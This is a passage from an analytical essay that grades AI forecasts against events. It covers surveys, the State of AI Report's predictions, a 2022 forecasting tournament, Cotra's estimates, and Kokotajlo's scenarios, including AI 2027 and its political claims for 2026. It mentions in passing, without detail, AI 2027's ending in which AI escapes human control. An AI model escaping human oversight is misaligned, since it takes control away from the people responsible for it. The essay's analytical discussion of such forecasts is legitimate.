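Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings in its own safety framework. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up, so the forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few for that score to mean much. Each outcome also depended on both a model being capable enough and OpenAI declaring that it was. Nobody could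 score the fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

### Revenue and public concern

Revenue was the biggest surprise. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year the three companies were earning at an annual rate of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents simply multiplied the starting figure by two or three, and would have guessed too low even with the updated figure. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, while revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

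The revenue error belongs with the technology forecasts rather than with forecasts of how society would respond to AI, because revenue measures adoption. It comes from millions of people and firms deciding to pay for a product they find useful, and it can grow without any government, electorate or army deciding anything. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes revenue and adoption rising together, with record revenue growth at the leading companies and generative AI reaching nearly 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market introduction. The error therefore counts against the claim that technology is easier to forecast. It also shows a limit to the argument that many separate decisions average out. Averaging removes the quirks of individual buyers, but not the effect of a change that reaches all of them at once, such as a much better product.

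So the survey asked only one question about a political reaction, and it concerned public opinion. The polling company Gallup asks Americans each month to name the country's most important problem, and the survey's respondents forecast the share who would name computers or technology. A rise in that share isn't itself a political response, but it would make one more likely.

The ratio of seven or nine makes this error look worse than it was, because dividing by a change close to zero gives a large number. The forecast for public concern was 3.2 times too high and the forecast for revenue was 1.9 times too low, which is a much smaller difference. The result also rests on very few people, since 0.625% of a poll of a thousand is about six respondents. Sampling error alone could produce a rise as small as the one Gallup found, so concern may not have risen at all. A forecast that repeated the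 previous year's figure would have been off by about a quarter of a point, while the median forecast was off by 1.4 points.

The error may also have more to do with the forecasters than with the question. People who worry about AI every day can overestimate how much others do. Ten members of a Harvard AI safety student group answered the same question on the forecasting site Metaculus in February 2025 (*What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement as the US's most important problem*, 2025). Their estimate of 1.24% was closer but still twice the result. But Lifland reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the staff of the AI Futures Project, who expect very fast progress, did particularly well on public concern compared with other respondents.

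The ranges in the last column of the table also weaken the case. Respondents were wrong about public concern, but they seem to have known that they might be, since their ranges contained the true value 73% of the time. That is slightly better than for Cybench and much better than for revenue.

### The State of AI Report's graded forecasts

A survey with one political question provides little evidence, so a longer record helps. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months, which its team grades a year later as hits, partials or misses. A partial was right in direction but failed a specific condition. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists and categorizes all 69 forecasts graded since 2018. Counting them by category gives the following totals.

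| Category | Hits | Partials | Misses | Full hits | With half credit for partials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 | 3 | 5 | 56% | 64% |
| Industry | 7 | 1 | 3 | 64% | 68% |
| Hardware | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| Policy | 3 | 3 | 1 | 43% | 64% |
| Geopolitics | 2 | 2 | 3 | 29% | 43% |
| Media | 2 | 1 | 2 | 40% | 50% |
| Safety | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 63% |
| Investment | 1 | 1 | 2 | 25% | 38% |
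| Biology | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| Talent and tools | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| All | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

Policy and geopolitics forecasts together have 5 hits, 5 partials and 4 misses. Their hit rate is 36%, against 56% for research, which fits the claim that politics is harder to forecast. But the gap could easily be due to chance. If the two groups really had the same hit rate, a gap at least this large would occur about 31% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. Reliably detecting a true gap of this size would take about 100 forecasts of each kind, and the team makes about two political ones a year. The miss rates are nearly identical, at 28% for research and 29% for politics, so the hit rate is lower for politics because more of its forecasts were only partly right.

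State of AI Report (2026), an audit of the team's first 59 forecast grades, concludes that the team forecast AI and the companies building it more accurately than it forecast governments and corporate deals. This conclusion is stronger than the grades support. Policy scored 67% with half credit and research scored 63%, and the finding about governments depends on four geopolitics forecasts. The weakness with deals looks better supported, because investment and hardware forecasts often failed when they named a particular kind of transaction, such as a merger of chip start-ups that never happened.

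The categories also don't reliably show whose actions decided the outcome. One of the two correct geopolitics forecasts was that a Chinese laboratory would make a research breakthrough, which is a technology forecast. The forecast that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm is listed under hardware, but the companies gave up because of regulatory challenges (State of AI Report, *The Calls We Got Right*, 2026). Selecting only the forecasts whose outcome depended on a government or the public leaves 13, though some borderline cases required judgement.

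| Year made | Forecast | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A rich country blocks a US or Chinese firm from buying a leading machine-learning company | Miss |
| 2018 | Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms becomes part of the US–China trade war | Miss |
| 2020 | Nvidia does not complete its purchase of Arm | Hit |
| 2022 | A US, UK or EU politician backs regulating AI developers like biosafety laboratories | Miss |
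| 2023 | US or UK regulators investigate the Microsoft–OpenAI deal | Hit |
| 2023 | Global AI governance makes little progress beyond voluntary commitments | Hit |
| 2023 | A generative AI media company faces investigation over the 2024 US election | Partial |
| 2024 | A state's investment of over $10 billion in a US AI company leads to a security review | Partial |
| 2024 | The EU applies its AI Act more softly than expected | Partial |
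| 2025 | An AI-driven cyberattack leads to an emergency NATO or UN debate | Partial |
| 2025 | "AI neutrality" becomes a foreign-policy doctrine | Miss |
| 2025 | Opposition to data centres sways some US elections in 2026 | Partial |
| 2025 | The Supreme Court strikes down a presidential order against state AI laws | Partial |

That is 3 hits, 6 partials and 4 misses, or a hit rate of 23%. The gap with research is wider, but it would still arise by chance about 14% of the time. Anyone who sorts forecasts after seeing the grades can also bias the result unintentionally.

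Two of the three hits were forecasts that little would change. The other 11 forecasts required a government or the public to act, and only the one about Microsoft and OpenAI fully came true. Forecasts of little change did well outside politics too. The team correctly predicted that self-driving cars would stay largely in research and development in 2019 and that Nvidia's challengers would not significantly weaken its position in 2025. Its 2018 forecast that deep learning would keep dominating the field was graded partly correct. This fits Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, who, according to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of base rates for leadership and policy changes.

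The State of AI team avoids such forecasts because it regards them as easy and uninformative. It prefers specific events that are individually unlikely. Its hit rate is therefore a poor measure of how predictable politics is, because it depends on how unlikely the chosen events were. The team doesn't publish probabilities that would let readers adjust for this. Several of the political forecasts also needed two things to happen, such as a presidential order and then a court ruling against it. If two independent events each have a 60% chance, both will happen only 36% of the time. The data-centre forecast was graded as partially correct mainly because the grading came before the November elections.

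The team grades its own forecasts, and some of its grades are generous. One research hit was a 2021 forecast that a small model would match the best score on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model the team cites scored slightly lower and had about a fifth of the parameters. The team counted another research forecast as a hit because two systems "make progress in this direction". Changing both grades to partials would cut the gap in hit rates between research and the two political categories from 20 points to 9. A strict grader would lower some political grades too. For example, the forecast about an investigation over the 2024 election got a partial even though the team's comment begins "Not yet".

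A one-year limit can turn a forecast that was early into a miss, as it did with the 2018 forecast about chips and the trade war. The team graded it a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Someone planning a supply chain in 2018 would probably have found it more useful than most of the hits. The same thing happens to technology forecasts. In 2023 the team predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model, graded this a miss a year later, and now says the grade is out of date. However, a forecaster can learn more from being early about technology than from being early about a government's response. When spending has reached $400 million, the forecaster can see how far it still has to go and roughly how fast it is growing, but there is no comparable measure of how close a government is to restricting chips.

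### The 2022 tournament

The best evidence against the claim comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and the rest experts in various fields, made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

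Participants badly underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

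| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these are treated as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58, so both groups would have done far better by assigning a probability of 0.5 each time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that both experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress in an earlier contest, in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmarks including MATH between 2021 and 2023.

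The superforecasters' $35 million estimate for the most expensive training run also came from this tournament. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, they expected spending on the largest runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, and experts expected 6% to 20%. Both forecasts were far below the 3.5-fold growth that Epoch AI later estimated.

Participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so a cautious tendency to underestimate technology can't explain all their errors. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

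The institute's summary doesn't score political questions separately, but one nuclear question is easy to score by hand. Participants estimated the probability that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports medians of 1.5% among 37 superforecasters and 2% among the four nuclear experts who answered. No such attack happened, so the Brier scores are 0.0002 and 0.0004, thousands of times better than the superforecasters' score on AI.

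That comparison overstates the political forecasters' skill, because nuclear attacks are rare and almost any sensible person would have given a low number. It also obscures a real disagreement about the base rate of hostile nuclear use. Some participants put it at one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether Hiroshima and Nagasaki count separately. Others excluded the Second World War as exceptional and got zero. One team noted that such choices could change the estimate tenfold or more, which makes this a severe case of the reference-class problem. Yet if no attack occurred, the scores of a forecaster who said 0.3% and one who said 3% would differ by less than 0.001.

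Across all 38 questions, individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did better and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The institute attributes these results to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, though the AI questions were of neither kind.

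The tournament and AI Digest's survey support opposite conclusions, probably in part because different kinds of people took part. Many of the 2022 participants had built their records on world events, where little usually changes from one year to the next, and they did well on nuclear war but badly on AI. AI Digest's respondents expected dramatic change, and they did well on benchmarks but badly on public opinion, which hardly changed. This doesn't explain why the first group expected too much of climate technology or why the second underestimated revenue. The second group also had two more years of data on language models and only one year to forecast. Some forecasts of rapid AI progress in 2025 were also too high. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress ran at about 65% of the pace in its scenario.

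### Cotra's scores for 2025 and 2026

Cotra took AI Digest's survey on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3, and came third. In her review of her answers, she found that, like the crowd, she had forecast far too little revenue, at about $17 billion, and somewhat too much public concern. She also overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. At first she thought she had misread the revenue question as asking for the whole year's total, which did come to about $17 billion. Then she realised she had multiplied the survey's starting figure by what seemed a reasonable amount, as many others had.

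For 2026 she published her medians and her 20th-to-80th percentile ranges, so readers can see where she felt least sure.

| Quantity at the end of 2026 | Median | 20th to 80th percentile | Ratio of high to low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task that AI completes half the time (METR's time horizon) | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | 2.7 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion | 5 |
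| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 1% to 7% | 7 |

Cotra was most confident about capability and least confident about the public, as one would expect if reactions are harder to forecast than technology. But her task-length forecast, which had the narrowest range, was the first to look wrong. By early March, she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), it already seemed clearly too conservative.

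In August she checked ten other forecasts, each about a particular task. She had given AI about an 80% chance of managing five of them by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing five harder ones. Several AI systems had already earned perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and one model had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests. She judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. She also relied heavily on two AI models to help score the forecasts.

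Her forecasts of revenue and public concern can't be scored until the year ends. The same is true of AI Digest's second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026 and, like the first, asked the same people about benchmarks, revenue and public opinion.

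## Two detailed scenarios checked against events

Someone writing a scenario has to explain how benchmarks, revenue and public concern affect one another, while survey respondents answer questions about each one separately. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, has written one AI scenario with dated events and led work on another. Both are old enough to check, at least in part.

### How Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 essay

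Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* (2021) more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and carried on to 2026. He thought most stories about the future go wrong because the author starts from an ending and arranges events to reach it, so at each step he asked what would really happen next. When he could think only of something that seemed implausible, he wrote it down and moved on. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly. He wrote that anyone who held that against him should produce their own story from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate.

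Each year of the essay is a conditional forecast that assumes all the earlier years. The probability of the whole story is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{story}) = P(y_{2022}) \times P(y_{2023}\mid y_{2022}) \times \dots \times P(y_{2026}\mid y_{2022},\dots,y_{2025})$$

Kokotajlo didn't assign a probability to any of these terms, so a grader can't compute a Brier score and can only count how many of the claims came true.

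In the technical story, companies turn large models into chatbots in 2022. By 2023 the biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and earn that back within about a year. Growth in model size stops in 2024 and the hype fades. In 2025 developers concentrate on making models run for longer before they answer, using what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies", in which several model components divide up a task. AI assistants finally work in 2026. The political story mostly starts in 2024, when states, campaigns and technology companies use AI to persuade and censor people. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, and Western governments are too polarised to do much.

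### The score for 2022 to 2024

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) picks out 35 claims from the first three years of the story and grades each one.

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Total | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

The original post's column totals, 8 partly right and 6 wrong, contain an addition mistake. The post also reports an average of 1.43 points per claim on a scale from 0 to 2, but the counts in the table give 1.34. The scorer graded the claims in about an hour, mostly by intuition, so small differences mean little.

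The scorer also rated how hard each claim was to predict, from 1 for something generally known already to 5 for something with no trend to go on. Kokotajlo's outright errors were all on fairly speculative claims, rated 3 or higher. For comparison, an earlier study that used the same scale gave the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov an average of 0.82 for correctness, although he was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

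The fall from 78% to 44% is expected when each year's predictions build on the previous year's. But the 2024 section also contains most of the political material, and the 2022 and 2023 sections contain very little, so the totals can't separate the effect of looking further ahead from the effect of moving into politics. After skimming the list, the scorer had the impression that specific technical claims did better than broad social ones, but did not count them separately.

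The two claims that seemed most wrong to the scorer were about the AI market and chip supply, not politics. Kokotajlo had written that the hype would fade in 2024 as chatbots ran out of new users, and that new factories would ease the chip shortage. Seven chip factories opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three looked capable of making chips relevant to AI. Even for technical predictions, whether one counts as correct can depend on the grader. The scorer ranked the claim that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 among the most impressive. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine Asterisk, Collier (2026) suggested to Kokotajlo that the same claim was wrong because some bigger models did appear, and Kokotajlo agreed.

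Kokotajlo's best forecast was the path from chatbots to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. He told Collier that he had kept asking what the obvious next step was. A model that predicts text can learn to write it, a model that writes can leave notes to itself while it works on a problem, and several such models can check each other's work. He said he was lucky to get the years right. He was partly wrong about how agents would be trained. He expected developers to use games, especially the negotiation board game Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research.

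The essay also contains one clearly correct political forecast. In his section on 2024, Kokotajlo described a "full-on chip battle" between the United States and China, with export controls. The United States imposed its controls in October 2022, so he predicted the response correctly but dated it two years too late.

### AI propaganda and the divided internet

The forecast of a divided internet required technology companies to use AI to censor posts and nudge users' opinions, people who disliked this to build rival services, and most users then to settle in one camp and absorb its views. In the essay, Mormons create a "Christian Coalition" version of the internet with its own email, social network and payment processor, all full of bugs.

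Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically got this prediction wrong. Elon Musk bought Twitter, but many left-wing users stayed. Rival networks such as Truth Social and Bluesky exist, but Kokotajlo conceded that they hadn't needed AI to get started.

His explanation is that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to be openly on the left and to moderate their platforms accordingly. He assumed this would continue, that AI would make it more effective, and that it would produce a backlash. Instead it became uncool for companies to behave that way, and some switched to supporting Donald Trump.

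This is trend extrapolation applied to politics. Kokotajlo had forecast the growth of AI models in much the same way, by extending the trend in Cotra's work. The two trends seem to differ in what kept them going. Every AI developer had a commercial reason to keep spending more, whereas the politics of technology companies depended largely on a few executives who could change their minds. Forecasters in 2021 also had no long record of such reversals, so they couldn't estimate an error range as Farmer and Lafond did for technology prices.

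Collier gave a more technological explanation. Models from different companies, including Chinese ones, give similar answers on many controversial questions, perhaps because they learn from similar texts, and developers have found it hard to train in a partisan slant. She also thought people are hard to persuade on their core political beliefs. If she is right, the essay's biggest political error came partly from overestimating what AI could do. Kokotajlo found her point about the models plausible. He used to blame slow adoption by governments, companies and parties, but he now doubts that explanation too.

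Outsiders don't know how much AI propaganda there is. Nye would call this a secret, because the people who run networks of fake accounts have the figures but don't publish them. Kokotajlo said the effect might be as big as he had predicted without anyone noticing, or small enough to ignore. His forecast of four separate internets can't be defended the same way, because such a split would be easy to notice.

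### AI 2027 and its first grades

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) used the same year-by-year method with more preparation, including trend extrapolation, expert interviews and comments from hundreds of readers. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its AI research. By March 2027 the company has an AI that codes better than any human. In the summary given by Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the US government begins to take AI seriously in early 2027 and treats the companies more like defence contractors, without fully nationalising them, while China steals the leading American model. The story then has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the leaders slow down.

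In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its claims about 2025. It found that measured quantities were advancing at about 65% of the forecast pace overall, so a year of real progress covers about eight months of the scenario. The figure depends on the averaging method. Because seven of the 15 quantities concern computing power, the project first averaged within each category. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

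The accuracy of AI 2027's individual forecasts varied widely. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the score reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 104% of the predicted pace in one version of the forecast and 66% in another. There are two versions because the graph originally published contained an error. Its authors judged most of the scenario's descriptive claims to be on schedule, though the leading American companies were within two months of each other instead of the predicted three to nine.

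Governments barely figure in the results discussed, which concern test scores, revenue, company value, computing power and AI's help with research. In the part of the story set in 2025, the US government appears mainly as the audience for OpenBrain's assurance that its model will refuse malicious requests. The grade of 65% therefore applies to the technology forecasts. AI Futures Project left governments in the background on purpose, and its *About Us* says that major government intervention is unlikely before somebody builds an automated research engineer.

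The technical grade didn't stay at 65% for long either. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put reality five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

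That is a large surprise for professional AI forecasters, and it counts against the view that the technology is the easy part to forecast. But the February grade covered many quantities, while the November grade covers only AI's effect on the pace of research, which had been lagging in February. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues now think an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

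If the November estimate is roughly right, slow technology can't fully explain why any government response fails to appear on time. But governments can only respond to what they notice, and officials can't easily see how fast research is moving inside one company.

### The political claims for 2026

AI 2027 includes several political events dated to the middle or end of 2026.

| Claim in the scenario | Date | Record |
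|---|---|---|
| China begins to nationalise its AI research | Mid-2026 | The state plans to link up computing and pool data, while laboratories compete and raise money separately |
| A new zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant receives over 80% of China's new AI chips | Mid-2026 | The reported plans spread data centres across the country |
| The Pentagon quietly begins contracting directly with the leading AI company | Late 2026 | It signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 |
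| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Late 2026 | Reported marches in London and San Francisco drew hundreds and dozens, which doesn't settle the claim about Washington |

China is the most interesting case because the timing was close. In the scenario, China's leader has long distrusted software companies, but party hawks persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race. He orders companies to share their findings, and over the following year the best researchers join a single group.

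In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a draft plan to build connected data centres over five years. State telecoms companies would run most of them, and at least 80% of the equipment would come from Chinese suppliers. The following month, Chinese officials and engineers presented a decades-long project to join the country's computing power into one grid (Zhang, 2026, *National computing grid to become 'public utility'*). China has also set up a state company to pool data (The News International, *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*).

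None of these plans merges the research. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* describes DeepSeek and Zhipu, two leading Chinese AI companies, each pursuing AGI with its own money and staff. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, calls the competition among Chinese AI companies brutal, and Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the country's whole approach "managed pluralism". The state is moving closer to some of the companies. Exame's *China prepara plano de R$ 1,53 trilhão para expandir data centers* (2026) reports that a state AI fund planned to lead an investment of 3 to 4 billion yuan in DeepSeek. But Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reports that by October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with backing from Tencent, a private company. Raising money this way is hard to reconcile with a national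 research collective.

The claim about China probably deserves a grade of "partly right". The state did push much harder on AI at about the predicted time, but it centralised computing and data, not research. Kokotajlo got credit for predicting agents even though his route through Diplomacy was wrong, so giving him none here would be inconsistent. The forecast would still have badly misled anyone planning around it, because a single national laboratory calls for quite different policies from a dozen rivals sharing a power grid. The rivals could also be sharing some research in secret, and in the scenario this sharing starts with ideas alone, which outsiders would struggle to detect.

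The Pentagon forecast was wrong in the other direction. Kokotajlo and his coauthors guessed that the military would use an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible type of contract, but said they named it only to be specific. The Department of Defense signed a $200 million agreement of this type with OpenAI in June 2025, according to its contract announcements. That was about two months after the scenario came out and well over a year ahead of its schedule. As with the chip controls, a government acted sooner than Kokotajlo expected.

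Public protests included marches, a student walkout and a bus tour. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that more than 300 people marched in London in February 2026 and hundreds joined a later march. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that dozens marched in September. Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) covers a nationwide protest in which students walked out of classes and teachers joined them to ask for fewer screens in schools. Al Bayan's *قواعد ترامب تصطدم بعمالقة التقنية وتناهض «الذكاء الفائق»* describes a five-week bus tour with more than 35 stops, organised by a conservative group called Humans First to demand local control over data centres.

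The scenario's protesters are worried about their jobs, while the real ones also talked about extinction, electricity bills and classrooms, and many of them met in small groups far from Washington. A forecast of rising opposition would have done well, but the size and location of a single march are much harder to predict. In the same section of the scenario, the stock market rises by 30% in 2026, which can't be checked until the end of December and isn't a political response.

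### Why detailed stories struggle with institutions

Every added detail makes a story less likely to be true. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Yet readers tend to find a story more likely when it has more detail. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. They reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that the second group gave the higher probability, although its version required two events instead of one.

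This matters a great deal to someone who plans around a scenario's last step, because that step usually depends on all the earlier ones. It matters less when grading the scenario claim by claim, since ten steps at 80% each should still produce about eight correct claims.

Technical forecasts also depend on several steps, so the arithmetic alone can't explain why Kokotajlo did better on agents than on the internet. One likely reason is that there are often several ways to reach the same technical result. If three companies each try a different method with an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. Kokotajlo could pick the wrong method and still be right that agents would arrive. There are far fewer ways for Chinese AI research to be nationalised, because a small number of people have to choose it.

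Another weakness is that a scenario's author has to invent all of those people's motives. The Chinese leader in AI 2027 acts out of fear of losing a race to AGI. The plan Bloomberg described is part of a programme that also covers water and electricity, which looks more like ordinary industrial policy. The two motives can lead to announcements in the same month but very different institutions. Authors can also guess well. In AI 2027, advisers tell the US president that nationalisation would kill the goose that lays the golden eggs, and according to Al Bayan, Trump has used nearly the same image for AI and data centres.

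Kokotajlo and his co-authors tried to reduce this problem by having other people play the parts. The AI Futures Project has run a four-hour exercise more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 players who start from the scenario's situation in April 2027. Most runs end in superintelligence, but the governments' behaviour varies much more. In some runs they do almost nothing, in others somebody invades Taiwan, and a few end in a world war. This fits the idea that responses are harder to forecast than technology, though the set-up may explain some of the difference, since every run begins after a company has built a superhuman coder.

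A vivid story with a single date can also make readers forget the alternatives. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to their website explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still have only a modest probability if the rest is spread over decades.

The usual remedy is to write several scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, arranges its scenarios by the speed of AI progress and how concentrated development is. In its scenario "The Plateau", models still make basic reasoning mistakes in 2026 and American investment stalls. The investment part has already proved wrong, since Bloomberg puts the leading American companies' planned AI spending for 2026 at $725 billion. Having several scenarios makes it easier to drop one when events rule it out, but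 it doesn't show how likely the remaining ones are.

### Scenarios as preparation

Scenario planning grew out of military work. In the 1950s, Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote stories about how a nuclear war might start and proceed, partly because nobody had experienced one. The oil company Shell took up the method, and Pierre Wack, who led much of that work, described it in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985).

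Wack thought conventional forecasts were dangerous because they were often right. They assume tomorrow will resemble today, which it usually does, so managers learn to trust them, and then the forecasts fail when the world changes. The "nothing changes" forecast has this weakness. Wack judged a scenario by whether it changed how managers saw their business.

Wack's best-known example is political. In the early 1970s his team asked why the oil-producing countries would keep raising their output. They found that no country had both large reserves and enough use at home for the extra income, so those with plenty of oil would do better to leave some of it in the ground. The team concluded that a supply crisis was coming and told Shell's managers so before the embargo of October 1973. By his account, Shell responded faster than its rivals.

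Wack's team worked out what each government would gain from a decision, using facts about reserves and spending that changed slowly, so they didn't need to guess a particular ruler's mood. This suggests that some responses can be forecast when the incentives are strong and visible. However, the evidence comes mainly from Wack himself, and a famous success is little guide to how often Shell's scenarios prepared managers for things that never happened. Organisations can also prepare without scenarios, for instance by settling in advance who makes which decisions in an emergency.

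A scenario written to prepare people can be useful even if none of it comes true. That defence applies only partly to AI 2027, which states on its website that its goal is predictive accuracy. It therefore also has to be judged on how well its predictions match events.

Kokotajlo also defends scenarios on the grounds that writing a story raises questions nobody had asked. When he reached 2026 in his first essay, he had to decide what chatbots would tell users who asked whether they had feelings, a question he told Collier he thought of only because he had got to that point in the story. He guessed that companies would begin with a stock denial and that customers would push them towards more interesting answers. He considers this partly right, since companies did start with denials and have since tried different approaches, but he thinks he gave too much weight to market pressure. He also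 says that writing a possibility out in full can show that it is inconsistent. He presents scenarios as an addition to ordinary forecasting with probabilities, and the record supports that modest claim.

### A vice president reads the scenario

In May 2025, about seven weeks after AI 2027 came out, US Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Because AI 2027 forecasts what the US government will do, it may be a reflexive forecast, meaning one that influences the events it predicts.

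Vance's remark shows only that he read the forecast. For the forecast to have changed the outcome, reading it must have changed what he believed, the new belief must have changed a decision, and the decision must have changed what happened. Nobody has shown any of those steps. It is also unclear which way the forecast would influence a reader, who could want to slow AI down because of the ending in which it escapes human control, or speed it up because China steals the leading model. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said that he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The leaders in the scenario reason the same way, but Vance could easily have thought so before he read it.

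Chinese readers may have seen a different version of the AI 2027 scenario. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that mainstream coverage left out the race to superintelligence between China and the United States, but warned against reading too much into a single case. Any effect of the scenario on Chinese decisions would therefore depend on which version officials saw.

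Reflexivity also makes the scenario harder to grade. Lifland and colleagues make their forecasts for 2027 conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down by much. In the same post, they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments or companies took that advice, the condition would fail and nobody could score the forecasts.

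## Whether the US government will run advanced AI development

*AI 2027* describes one way for the US government to get involved in AI development, but gives no odds for the others. Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025), at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimate the odds of several in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. They asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy how likely a government-led project was to build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. The average answer was 34%. They also collected data on 35 past American innovations, which gave estimates from 23% to 78%, depending on how the innovations were grouped.

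### What the workshop asked

"Will the government control AI?" is too vague to score, so Anderson-Samways and Delaney defined both "government control" and "AI". They define the AI system, which they call AIR-10, as one that makes leading teams' research on algorithms ten times as fast. A test could give some teams ten weeks without any AI released after 2022 and others one week with the new system, then have judges compare the results without knowing which team produced which. If nobody runs the test, a panel of experts would decide whether a system qualifies.

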